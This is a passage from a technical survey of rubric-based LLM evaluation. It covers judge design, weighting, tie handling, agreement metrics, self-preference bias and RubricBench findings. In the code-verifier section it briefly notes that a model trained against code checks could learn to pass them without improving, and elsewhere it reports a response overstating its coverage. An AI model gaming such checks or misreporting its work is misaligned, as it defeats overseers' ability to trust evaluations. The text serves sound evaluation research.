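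RuVerBench avoids this problem by using human labels, and its results favor separate calls mainly for long outputs. On coding sessions, every model tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. On research reports, the changes were small and went both ways. Huynh and colleagues also used human scores for comparison when they found large gains from separate calls on instruction-following, so the direction of the effect seems secure for that task.

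Scoring each criterion in a separate call costs less than the number of calls suggests. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, scoring the whole rubric in one call reduced the cost by about 45% for the GPT and Gemini judges and by 18% for DeepSeek. Either way, the judge's reasoning about each criterion probably accounts for most of the cost. That reasoning is worth the money, since writing a rationale before the verdict raised accuracy by 6.7 to 9.0 points in RubricEval.

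Judges' scores are also closer together when the judges check each rubric item in a separate call and give a rationale. Three judges scored the same set of responses between 55% and 80% when they checked whole lists without a rationale, and between 62% and 74% with separate calls and rationales.

### Replacing the verifier with code

Some criteria don't need a model. GPT-4o gave the right verdict on only 61.3% of RubricEval's criteria about the order of items, and a few lines of code could check many of these.

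In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) have a language model translate every criterion, even a vague one such as cogency, into a Python function. A function can contain conditions. For example, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, it can reward other antibiotics and deduct points for recommending amoxicillin without a warning. Some versions also call text-processing tools, for example to detect negation. The model writes the code once per dataset, and scoring then requires no language model.

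| Method | HealthBench | ArgQuality (arguments) | HelpSteer (assistant replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B checks the written criteria | 52% | 76% | 62% |
| Code by Gemini 3.5 Flash, no tools | 48% | 82% | 75% |
| Code by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a wide range of tools | 42% | 91% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 chooses without a rubric | 64% | 90% | 79% |

The code in the second row ran about 192 times as fast as the Qwen verifier, but its advantage in accuracy is less certain. Dhole and colleagues count ties as errors, and yes-or-no verdicts on 5 to 14 equally weighted criteria will tie far more often than functions that award points. The best of their nine versions also differs between datasets, so a team wouldn't know in advance which to pick. On HealthBench, none did better than 53%.

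They also warn that a model trained against such code could learn to pass its checks without improving its answers. It is safest to use code for criteria that involve counting or matching, such as word limits and required headings, and have a model judge the rest.

### Each response alone, or both side by side

A verifier that scores one response at a time produces scores that a team can store and reuse. Eight responses need eight scores, while comparing every pair would require 28 judgments. Separate scoring also removes any effect of the order in which the responses appear. Its main drawback is that short yes-or-no rubrics produce ties. A judge that compares two responses directly can detect smaller differences, but it can also rely on a general impression instead of the rubric.

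Side-by-side judging also makes self-preference worse. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied 12 models that judged their own responses and one another's. They measured the bias on criteria that a response had failed:

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

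If a judge wrongly passes 6% of its own failing responses and 4% of other models', the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, even if the judge is lenient with all models.

To have a reliable standard, Pombal and colleagues used criteria that a program can check. On IFEval, which has instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above 1 given the uncertainty. On LiveCodeBench, where each criterion is a test that a program has to pass, eight were clearly above 1. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5.

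GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio mostly compares small error rates. A strong model's mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the responses by how hard they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15 in every group that contained GPT-5 failures.

HealthBench has no such programs, so they compared each judge with the majority vote of five large models. After allowing for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points out of 100 more than the majority did, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 more. Two Llama models did not favor themselves. GPT-5 may have deserved some of its extra points, since the majority can be wrong, but a 4.6-point gap could decide how leading models rank.

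A judge's bias toward responses from its own model family matters most when only one response in a preference pair comes from that family. In JudgeBench, both responses in a pair come from the same model, so a judge from that model's family should favour them about equally. Chatbot Arena pairs come from different models, so a judge may favour the response from its own family. The simplest precaution is to use a judge unrelated to either model.

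### One call, or a majority of several

Repeating a check and taking the majority verdict helps when a model's answers vary, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. On RuVerBench, the improvement was larger for coding than for research reports, and nearly all of it came within three to five votes.

Votes from different models could correct such mistakes if the models made different mistakes. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by 16.1% on research and 20.6% on coding. If the overlap is the share of two models' combined errors that both made, independent errors would overlap by only roughly 4% and 7%, because models this accurate would rarely make the same mistake by chance.

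Rao and Callison-Burch found much stronger overlap in errors on graded criteria. On the 84 items where Jev was most confident in a wrong answer, the three language-model judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. A panel that took the median grade was never clearly better than its most accurate member. Passing a decision model's uncertain verdicts to a language model saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single inexpensive judge.

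In Pombal and colleagues' IFEval tests, a panel of five models from different families reduced self-preference compared with its members, but didn't remove it, and was at least as accurate. A panel is therefore a reasonable safeguard against self-preference, but a team that mainly wants accuracy should first look for a better verifier.

### Weights and must-pass criteria

Yang and colleagues give a small example of how equal weights can fail. The rubric for a question whose correct answer is Canberra has one criterion for correctness and two for style. One response gives the right answer but fails both style criteria, and the other gives a wrong answer but meets both. With equal weights, the wrong answer scores higher because it meets two criteria and the right answer meets only one.

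| Scoring rule | Right answer | Wrong answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1/3 = 0.33 | 2/3 = 0.67 | Wrong answer |
| Correctness counts 2, each style criterion 1 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/4 = 0.50 | Tie |
| Correctness counts 3, each style criterion 1 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/5 = 0.40 | Right answer |
| Equal weights, but failing correctness gives a score of 0 | 0.33 | 0 | Right answer |

Correctness has to outweigh all the other criteria combined. With a weight of 3, it would only tie with the style criteria if someone added a third, and they would outweigh it after a fourth. This matters for methods that keep adding criteria.

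The must-pass rule in the last row works however many style criteria there are. But it makes the result depend on one check. If the verifier wrongly marks the right answer incorrect, that answer scores zero. Must-pass rules therefore suit requirements that are essential and easy to verify. They also need a fallback for when both responses fail.

Repetition causes a different problem. If two style criteria nearly duplicate each other, equal weights count one quality twice. The weights in Shen and colleagues' RRD counter this by giving less influence to criteria whose verdicts tend to rise and fall together. Whitening, a standard statistical method for removing correlations, illustrates the effect. It multiplies a list of equal weights by R^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the matrix of correlations between the criteria. Suppose that the two style criteria have a correlation of r with each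 other and none with correctness. The weights are then

correctness: 1; each style criterion: 1 / √(1 + r)

If the correlation r between the two style criteria is 0.8, each has a weight of 0.75. The wrong Canberra answer then scores 0.60 instead of 0.67, but it still beats the right answer, which scores 0.40. Even if the style criteria were almost identical, their combined weight would be 1.41, more than the weight of 1 for correctness. These weights correct for repetition, but someone still has to decide which criteria matter most.

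### When the rubric leaves the winner open

Many rubrics list criteria but never state how to trade them off. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with two responses to the question "How can I get to campus?" Response A suggests walking or taking the bus and compares them. Response B briefly recommends one option.

| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
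|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | met | not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | met | not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | not met | met | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | not met | met | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Response A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting and loses by the same margin under the second. The rubric gives no reason to prefer either weighting, so even correct verdicts on all four criteria don't determine a winner.

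Pan, Xia and colleagues propose calculating A's lead over B for every weighting that the rubric allows:

lead = Σ w_j (c_j(A) − c_j(B))

A wins if its lead over B is positive under every set of weights being considered, and B wins if that lead is always negative. Otherwise the winner is undecided until someone narrows the range of weights. Under the strictest version, which needs no weights, a response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none.

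In a test of whether judges respect this limit, six open models received the correct verdicts for pairs of responses, along with the strict rule and a ban on majority voting. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 pairs where the criteria conflicted. They made no mistakes on the pairs without a conflict. When a model chose the same response in both orders, it always chose the one that met more criteria, which the instructions had forbidden.

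Reasoning nearly eliminated these violations, which occurred in 2 of 9,720 judgments in a related test. But reasoning can't determine how to trade off criteria when the instructions don't specify it. Given such instructions, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 176 of 400 judgments on conflicting pairs. In 119 of those, it didn't state its assumption about the criteria's importance.

Most comparisons may not need weights. HUMAINE is a dataset in which people rated pairs of responses on four broad criteria and chose an overall winner. The strict rule decided 78% of its 30,425 test comparisons and contradicted the rater's overall choice in only 0.9% of the cases where both gave a winner. Allowing each weight to vary between 0.20 and 0.40 decided another 2.5% of comparisons, with 3.9% disagreement. A rubric with 20 narrow criteria would probably produce many more conflicts.

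Who supplies the verdicts can matter far more than the rule applied to them. In MultiPref, another dataset, four people rated each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The strict rule contradicted a person's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 cases when it used that person's own ratings, and in 28.8% when it used the average ratings of the other three. Changing the weights would not fix a verifier that applies a different standard of "helpful" from the people whose preferences it should predict.

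### What to do with ties

Suppose a method picks the labelled winner in 600 of 1,000 pairs, picks the other response in 200 and ties on 200. Its accuracy is 60% if ties count as errors, 70% if each tie earns half credit and 75% if ties are left out. A second method that picks the labelled winner in 680 pairs and never ties has an accuracy of 68%, so it beats the first method only if ties count as errors.

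Giving ties half credit is the fairest default, since a coin toss would earn the same on average. Leaving ties out rewards a method for deciding only the easy pairs, so evaluators who do this should also report how many pairs remain. If a system has to pick a winner, a judge can compare the tied responses directly. This will often raise accuracy, but the results on those pairs measure the judge rather than the rubric.

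### How judges misapply correct rubrics

On RubricBench, judges with human-written rubrics reach only about 85% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest partly to genuinely ambiguous preferences and partly to judges' errors in applying the rubric. They describe four kinds of error:

- The judge notices that a response fails an essential requirement, then chooses it anyway for some other merit, such as a better explanation.
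- The judge gives the criteria different priorities from the ones their author intended.
- Both responses meet every criterion, and the judge invents a new one to break the tie.
- The request is impossible as stated, and the judge rewards a superficial success, such as code that compiles but doesn't do the task.

In a case of the second kind, the rubric requires a screenplay about a real quarterback from the NFL, the American professional football league. Response A is a screenplay with an invented quarterback. Response B names a real quarterback but places him in college football, and it isn't a screenplay. The judge concluded that both failed the NFL requirement and chose A because it met four of the five criteria.

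Zhang and colleagues call this a misapplication, but a score with equal weights would also have chosen A. If the rubric's author meant the real name to matter more than the format, the rubric needed a weight or a must-pass rule. Without either, the judge used a majority vote, as the models did in Pan, Xia and colleagues' tests.

The most direct remedy is to have the model judge each criterion and a program calculate the winner from those verdicts. This prevents a good explanation from outweighing a failed must-pass criterion, and the program applies the weights and tie rule as written. Impossible requests need their own criterion, such as whether the response acknowledges the limits of what it can do.

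## Measuring agreement with human judgments

An evaluator can compare a rubric's scores with people's choices between responses or with the scores from an expert's rubric. The evaluator can also compare the rubric's text with the expert's, or check whether different judges give the same scores. These measures often rank methods differently, and the human labels behind them are also uncertain.

### Preference accuracy

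In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang and colleagues measure preference accuracy with half credit for ties. This measure doesn't show how often the rubric reached a decision. A rubric that decides every pair and gets 60% right has the same accuracy, 60%, as one that ties on 60% of pairs and gets 75% of the others right. The second may be more useful, because its decisions are more reliable and a person can look at the ties. Evaluators should therefore also publish the share of ties.

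Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between two scores. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, add a measure that includes it, the paired Cohen's d:

d = average lead of the preferred response / standard deviation of those leads

A general-purpose rubric scored the preferred research reports higher on average (d = 0.19), but it picked the preferred report in only 48.8% of pairs, slightly below chance. Ties probably explain the low accuracy, because this version of accuracy counts them as errors. If the score differences were normally distributed with no ties, a d of 0.19 would mean an accuracy of about 58%.

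### Selective accuracy and the pairs it leaves out

Selective accuracy counts only the pairs whose rubric scores differ by more than a set margin. Tkachenko and colleagues use a margin of 0.10 because smaller differences may only reflect the verifier's inconsistency. The measure shows how reliable a rubric is when its scores clearly favor one response. But, as with leaving out ties, a method can score higher by deciding only the easy pairs.

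Tkachenko and colleagues' results on RubricBench are a good example. They scored each of its 1,147 pairs three times, for a total of 3,441 comparisons. The agentic baseline is OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent that had no restrictions on how it wrote the rubric. They do not report the last column, which is recalculated from the published figures.

| Method | Criteria per rubric | Comparisons kept | Selective accuracy | Accuracy with half credit for the rest |
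|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubricon | 17.3 | 1,760 (51%) | 59.8% | 55.0% |
| Agentic baseline | 20.0 | 1,576 (46%) | 59.3% | 54.3% |
| RRD | 20.5 | 1,938 (56%) | 58.7% | 54.9% |
| OpenRubrics | 7.2 | 2,133 (62%) | 57.5% | 54.6% |

For Rubricon, 59.8% of 1,760 comparisons is about 1,052 correct picks. Giving half credit for each of the 1,681 dropped comparisons adds 840.5, for a total of about 1,892.5, or 55.0% of all 3,441 comparisons.

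The agentic baseline falls from second place to fourth, and the gap between the best and worst methods shrinks from 2.3 points to less than one. Neither ranking is reliable, since the standard errors of the selective accuracies are between 1.7 and 1.9 points. The recalculation also assumes that every small difference in score is equally likely to be right or wrong. Small differences are probably right slightly more than half the time, and checking whether that rate varies by method would require the raw scores.

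A fixed margin also affects short and long rubrics differently. If a rubric has seven equally weighted criteria, meeting one more raises the score by 0.14, which exceeds the margin. With 20 criteria, a response must meet three more to exceed it. This helps explain why OpenRubrics keeps the most comparisons, but length can't be the only reason, because RRD keeps far more than the agentic baseline with rubrics of about the same length. Comparing methods on the same share of pairs would be fairer, for instance on the half where each method's scores differ most.

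### Rank correlation with an expert's rubric

Where a dataset has expert rubrics but no preference labels, an evaluator can compare how the generated and expert rubrics rank the same responses, as Tkachenko and colleagues did for each step of Rubricon. If no scores tie, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of responses and d is the difference between a response's two ranks. With their eight responses per prompt, swapping two neighbours lowers ρ by 0.024, whether they are the best two responses or the worst two. For a developer who only wants to keep the best response, the first mistake matters and the second doesn't.

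The measure treats the expert's rubric as correct, even if the expert forgot some criteria. It also depends on the verifier, the model that applies both rubrics. If the verifier scores confident answers too high, it may do so under both rubrics and make the rankings look more alike than they should.

Tkachenko and colleagues compared their verifier, GPT-5 mini, with experts on more than 3,400 verdicts from ProfBench. Cohen's kappa was 0.58, which indicates moderate agreement. On a subset of 367 criteria, the verifier gave the same verdict as the experts 72.5% of the time and non-experts did so 64.0% of the time, so the verifier is a better stand-in for an expert than a layperson is.

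Correlation with expert rubrics and agreement with preferences can also lead to very different judgments of a method. OpenRubrics has the lowest average correlation of the methods Tkachenko and colleagues tested, yet it comes within half a point of Rubricon in the last column of the table above, though on different prompts.

### Overlap with a human rubric

Zhang and colleagues compare the criteria themselves. Someone, or a model, decides which generated criteria match which human ones, and three measures follow:

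recall = human criteria with at least one match / all human criteria

unmatched share = generated criteria with no match / all generated criteria

F1 = 2 × recall × (1 − unmatched share) / (recall + 1 − unmatched share)

Suppose the request is to explain blockchain to someone's grandparents. The human rubric says the answer should mention shared copies, avoid jargon, make an everyday comparison and give a use. A generated rubric has six criteria. Two are about shared copies, one is about jargon and one is about uses. The other two, a limit of 200 words and a mention of cryptography, match nothing in the human rubric. Recall is 3/4 because the generated rubric omits the everyday comparison. The unmatched share is 2/6, so precision is 4/6 and F1 is 0.71.

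If the generator repeated the jargon criterion four more times in different words, F1 would rise to 0.77, because every repeat counts as matched. The measures also don't account for weights, so omitting the most important criterion lowers the scores no more than omitting a minor one.

Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched share the "hallucination rate", which is too harsh because some unmatched criteria may well be valid. The word limit, for example, might be a sensible requirement that the human authors missed or left out. RubricBench's reviewers also kept only criteria that both annotators supported, which may have excluded valid ones. Low recall is stronger evidence of a bad rubric than a high unmatched share.

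### Agreement between judges

Inter-judge agreement requires no human labels. Its usual measure, Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The correction for chance agreement matters when most verdicts are the same. Two judges who each pass 90% of responses would agree 82% of the time even if their verdicts were unrelated. If they actually agree 85% of the time, alpha is about 1 − 0.15/0.18, or 0.17, so the rubric has done little to align them. Cohen's kappa gives the same result here, but alpha can also handle more than two judges and missing scores, and it can treat a near miss on a graded scale as a smaller disagreement.

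Roy and colleagues have three judges score pairs of responses, and calculate alpha from which response each judge scores higher. They also measure the flip rate, which is how often the winner changes when the same judge scores the pair again, and paraphrase stability, which is the rank correlation between scores under the original rubric and under reworded versions. Low alpha with few flips suggests that the judges interpret the rubric differently, while frequent flips suggest that even a single judge does not interpret it consistently.

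*Agreement Without Alignment* found that judges can agree more with one another without agreeing more with people. In one of Roy and colleagues' examples, a shop's policy allows 30 days to return electronics, but a fluent answer gives the limit as 60. A judge may score this answer highly if the rubric requires only that it be "helpful, factual, and clear", and if every judge does so, they will agree perfectly on a wrong score.

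### How human disagreement limits accuracy

Disagreement between annotators limits the accuracy that any method can reach, as it did on the older preference test sets. Lv and colleagues measured this disagreement on the 5,651 pairs of research reports they used for their rubric generator, QSRG. Three experts, from a pool of 16 with at least a master's degree, judged each pair. Each expert had to choose one report even if the two seemed equal, and the majority choice became the label.

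Before starting, each expert had to match at least 80% of the agreed labels on 20 practice pairs, and the guidelines explained what to do when a report was better in one respect and worse in another. Even so, two experts agreed on only 71.4% of pairs, and all three on 57.8%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.428, which is the value the formula gives if chance agreement is 50%: (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.428. Part of the disagreement arose because Lv and colleagues deliberately made the pairs hard to judge by keeping only the two best reports for each query.

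Agreement also depends on the topic. The last column below converts kappa back into the share of pairs on which two experts would agree, again assuming 50% chance agreement.

| Topic | Kappa | Implied agreement between two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67% |

An accuracy of 65% is therefore a better result on arts questions than on legal ones, and a method's overall accuracy depends partly on the mix of topics in the test.

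QSRG's best generator picked the majority's choice in 65.68% of the test pairs. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound and conclude that most of the remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs. But 71.4% is how often two individual experts agree, while the label is a majority of three, which can be more reliable than a single vote. The true limit depends on why the experts disagree:

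- Suppose that 43% of pairs have an obvious winner and the experts in effect toss a coin on the rest. Two experts would agree about 71.4% of the time, and no method could match the majority more often than that.
- Suppose instead that every pair has a better report and each expert independently recognises it 83% of the time. Two experts would again agree about 71.4% of the time, but the majority would be right on 92% of pairs, so a perfect method would reach 92%.

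Three votes per pair cannot distinguish these cases, because both predict the same share of unanimous votes. The generator has covered 73% of the distance between guessing and the limit in the first case, but only 37% in the second. The truth is probably in between, so there may be much more room for improvement than Lv and colleagues suggest. Collecting five or more votes on a sample of pairs would help settle the question.

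### Rubrics against direct comparison

Relying on preference labels assumes that people judge well when they compare two responses directly. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with practising lawyers by comparing direct comparisons with rubric scoring. They took 30 tasks, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favour, from a private benchmark owned by the legal AI company Harvey. Each task already had a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria, written by legal experts and reviewed by other experts.

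Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote responses at three intended levels: excellent, good and intermediate. Its instructions set the level for six qualities at once, including precision, completeness and willingness to take a position. It wrote 50 responses per level for each task, so that the results wouldn't depend on a single unusually good or bad response.

The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task they completed, they received one response from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, but not both. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgments.

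| | Direct comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the judgments on each task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of individual comparisons that favour the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Comparisons did better on every measure, but the correlations make the difference look larger than it is for an individual lawyer. With three levels and no ties, only four correlations are possible: 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. Swapping two neighbouring levels therefore lowers a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5. Pooling also cancels out individual errors, so the 0.908 correlation describes a panel's judgments, not those of a single lawyer, who was right 66.9% of the time. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task, and if each has a 67% chance of being right, a majority of 17 is right about 93%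 of the time.

Averaging rubric scores from more lawyers wouldn't necessarily help, because the average would approach whatever the rubric measures, which here seems only loosely related to the intended quality levels. When Yang, Chen and colleagues compared scores on individual criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Even between excellent and intermediate responses, the excellent one earned more points in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. Lawyers who scored the same response agreed moderately well, with a reliability of 0.442, so careless scoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

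All eight language models tested also did better with comparisons than with rubrics, and the gap was often wider than for people. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the higher-level response 89.0% of the time when it compared responses directly and 46.5% when it used the rubrics. For GPT-5.4, much of the problem was the criteria that subtract points, because it gave better responses more points but also deducted more from them. Without the deductions, it ranked excellent responses above intermediate ones on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. Removing the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' results. Anyone who uses negative weights with a model as verifier should therefore check the scores with and without those weights.

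### What constructed quality levels can and cannot show

The researchers built the levels so that both methods would be tested against the same outside standard. Defining quality by the lawyers' preferences would have made direct comparison win automatically, as defining it by the rubrics would have for rubrics. The levels can show whether a method detects a difference that the researchers introduced, but not whether that difference is what lawyers mean by quality.

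The levels are also noisy, because an instruction to be "excellent" doesn't guarantee a better response. In a preliminary check, GPT-5.4 preferred excellent responses to good ones only 69 times out of 100. Yang, Chen and colleagues deliberately kept the difference subtle so that comparisons would not be too easy, and a lawyer with over 30 years' experience had judged the differences realistic. Yet the seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience followed the intended order least, favouring the higher level in 55.7% of direct comparisons. Seven people are too few to prove much, but their choices are a reason not to assume the intended order is correct.

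Length is a more serious problem. The higher-level response was the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, and excellent responses were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. Length could have influenced the lawyers, although they can't simply have been picking the longer response, or they would have matched the intended order almost every time.

To find out how much, Yang, Chen and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons. The excellent response stayed the same, while Claude rewrote the weaker one to be longer than it by about as much as it had been shorter before. The share of choices for the excellent response fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helps the longer response equally in both versions and nothing else changes, then

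before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

where L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else, both in percentage points. L is 13.3 and Q is 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over guessing. With lengths balanced, lawyers would choose the excellent response 57.0% of the time. The margin of error is wide, and the effect of length isn't necessarily a bias. Longer legal advice may cover more exceptions, and the rewritten responses may have gained real content along with the extra words.

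The balanced figure of 57.0% is only 2.8 points above the rubrics' 54.2%. The two aren't directly comparable, because nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, and rubrics that reward completeness may have benefited from length too. Still, most of the advantage of direct comparison could come from length. Length may also explain why direct comparison was faster, since noticing that one memo is longer takes less time than checking its reasoning.

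The levels also raise or lower all six qualities together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but imprecise. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested such mixtures with GPT-5.4 as the only judge, and direct comparison still led by 13 points. A harder test for direct comparison would keep length constant and introduce one known flaw at a time, such as a missed deadline or a misquoted clause. Rubrics might do better on that test, because a criterion can specify exactly what the lawyer should check.

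## Testing model-written rubrics against human-written ones

In RubricBench, the same judge sees the same pairs with rubrics from different authors, so a change in its accuracy comes from the rubric.

### Pairs chosen to mislead a judge

Zhang and colleagues drew RubricBench's 1,147 pairs from existing datasets, including HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2. General chat makes up 36.5% of them, coding 23.9%, scientific and mathematical reasoning 23.8%, instruction-following 8.8% and safety 7.0%. They considered most pairs in the source datasets too easy and kept only those with at least one of these properties:

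- The prompt has several requirements, some of them unstated. A walking tour for elderly people, for example, needs rest breaks and accessible routes.
- The rejected response looks better. It is at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, has better formatting, or sounds more confident or technical.
- The final answer alone doesn't settle which response is better. To find such pairs, the team had judge models write out evaluations and kept examples with at least two kinds of reasoning error, such as an invented step or a forgotten instruction.

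One property was enough, so the rejected response doesn't look better in every pair.

### Accuracy with each kind of rubric

Each judge chose between the responses without a rubric, with a rubric it had written from the prompt, and with the human-written rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
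| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Replacing a judge's own rubric with a human-written one adds 22 to 28 points. A stronger judge doesn't make up for the lack of a human-written rubric. Gemini-3-Pro with its own rubric does much worse than GPT-4o-mini with a human-written one.

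The benefit of a judge's own rubric is much less certain. It adds 19 points for DeepSeek-v3.2 but only 1.6 to 6.5 for the other models, and each figure has a standard error of about 1 to 1.5 points. Published methods for generating rubrics did no better. TICK, CheckEval, RocketEval, Auto-Rubric and a prompt based on OpenRubrics scored between 45.2% and 58.1% across methods and models.

### An impossible request

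One user in RubricBench asks for Java code that converts SQL queries to queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and handles "all the cases". No program of reasonable size could do that. Response A converts only some queries, by matching text patterns, but claims to handle them all. Response B explains that covering every case isn't feasible and proposes code for a limited set of queries.

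| | Human rubric | Generated rubric |
|---|---|---|
| "All the cases" | The response must acknowledge that this is unrealistic | The response must do it |
| Other criteria | States what it supports and excludes, and implements that subset | Uses particular tools, such as the JSqlParser library, and a particular design pattern |
| Response A | Rejected for misleading the user about its coverage | Accepted |
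| Response B | Accepted | Rejected as incomplete |

The criterion is wrong, and the rubric has no item that rewards honesty about the limits. A better verifier wouldn't help, because Response B doesn't handle all the cases and the verifier correctly fails it on that criterion.

Zhang and colleagues also use this request as an example of a judge misapplying a human rubric. They say the judge was wrong to choose B, whose conversion logic consists only of comments. The two examples may come from different response pairs. If they come from the same pair, B is less clearly the better response than the table suggests.

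Another example is more debatable. A user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to ask for the rate rather than guess it. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so a response that assumes 3% scores better under it. Many users would probably prefer a figure calculated from a clearly stated assumption.

### Why safety scores collapse

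On the 80 or so safety pairs, accuracy was between 25% and 39% with generated rubrics and between 89% and 95% with human rubrics. In one pair, the user asks for a detailed description of a celebrity's headless body. The human rubric requires a brief, respectful refusal, but the generated one requires sensory details and dialogue, so the refusal loses the comparison.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often lack the safety awareness to propose such criteria themselves, but the instructions the models were given may be part of the reason. The OpenRubrics-based prompt asks for a checklist of whether a response "strictly and accurately follows all directives" in the request, which will tend to reward compliance when the request is harmful.

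Later results support this explanation. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) reran RubricBench with their own set-up. Gemini-3-Flash's own rubrics scored 50.0% on safety, compared with 25.3% in the original study. That is still no better than guessing, but the 25-point gap for the same model suggests that the wording of the instructions matters a great deal. A generator also can't infer a developer's refusal policy from a user's prompt. Testing it with the policy in its instructions would show whether it lacks judgment or just doesn't know the policy.

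### How much the rubrics overlap

Zhang and colleagues also matched the generated criteria to the human ones.

| Generator | F1 | Recall | Unmatched share | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 38.3% | 35.4% | 54.1% | 4.4 |
| CheckEval | 38.2% | 53.8% | 68.7% | 14.6 |
| OpenRubrics-based prompt | 31.5% | 47.5% | 72.6% | 15.4 |
| Auto-Rubric | 28.3% | 40.4% | 76.2% | 13.2 |
| TICK | 24.8% | 26.3% | 74.1% | 6.3 |

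Even CheckEval, which starts from dimensions that people chose, misses nearly half of the human criteria. Longer rubrics tend to recover more of the human criteria but also contain many criteria that match none of them.

The absolute scores depend heavily on what counts as a match. RubricBench counts two criteria as a match only if they accept and reject essentially the same responses. A language model made these decisions, and human experts agreed with it on 79% of a sample of 200. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared generated and expert rubrics on HealthBench and got F1 scores from about 0.5 down to 0.1, depending only on the definition of a match.

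A higher F1 also doesn't guarantee better verdicts. CheckEval has a higher F1 than the OpenRubrics-based prompt, but with DeepSeek-v3.2 it picked the preferred response less often (53.8% of pairs versus 57.8%).

Most unmatched criteria are probably reasonable. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was, from 1 for invented or irrelevant to 5 for essential. It gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of generated criteria and 10.1% of human ones, and the average ratings were close, at 3.68 and 3.83. The unmatched shares are far larger than 17.9%, so the generators' main problem seems to be missing important requirements rather than adding invented or irrelevant ones.

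### More samples and more revision

Extra computation didn't fix this. When Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 generated rubrics instead of 4, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash's stayed at about 57%. Repeated revision lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 46.7% to 45.7% and left Gemini-3-Flash's at about 58%.

Adding human criteria helped. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with two criteria chosen at random from the human rubric, about 17 points higher than with a complete generated rubric. With up to eight human criteria, it scored 85.3%.

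These tests covered only more sampling and more revision, not methods that show the generator other evidence. Sun and colleagues tried RRD, which refines its rubrics using sample responses, and found that it did no better than rubrics the judge wrote from the prompt. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, RRD scored 57.6% and the judge's own rubrics scored 59.0%.

### People using the same rubrics

To check that the generated rubrics were at fault and not the judges, Zhang and colleagues had two people with experience evaluating language models judge 100 random pairs under both kinds of rubric. The researchers then compared these results with a Gemini judge's results on the same pairs.

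| Evaluator | Generated rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 92% |
| Gemini | 54% | 83% |

Changing the rubric adds 29 to 31 points, while changing the evaluator adds 7 to 9. This is the study's best evidence that the rubric is the main problem. The comparison uses only 100 pairs, but the difference is too large to be chance.

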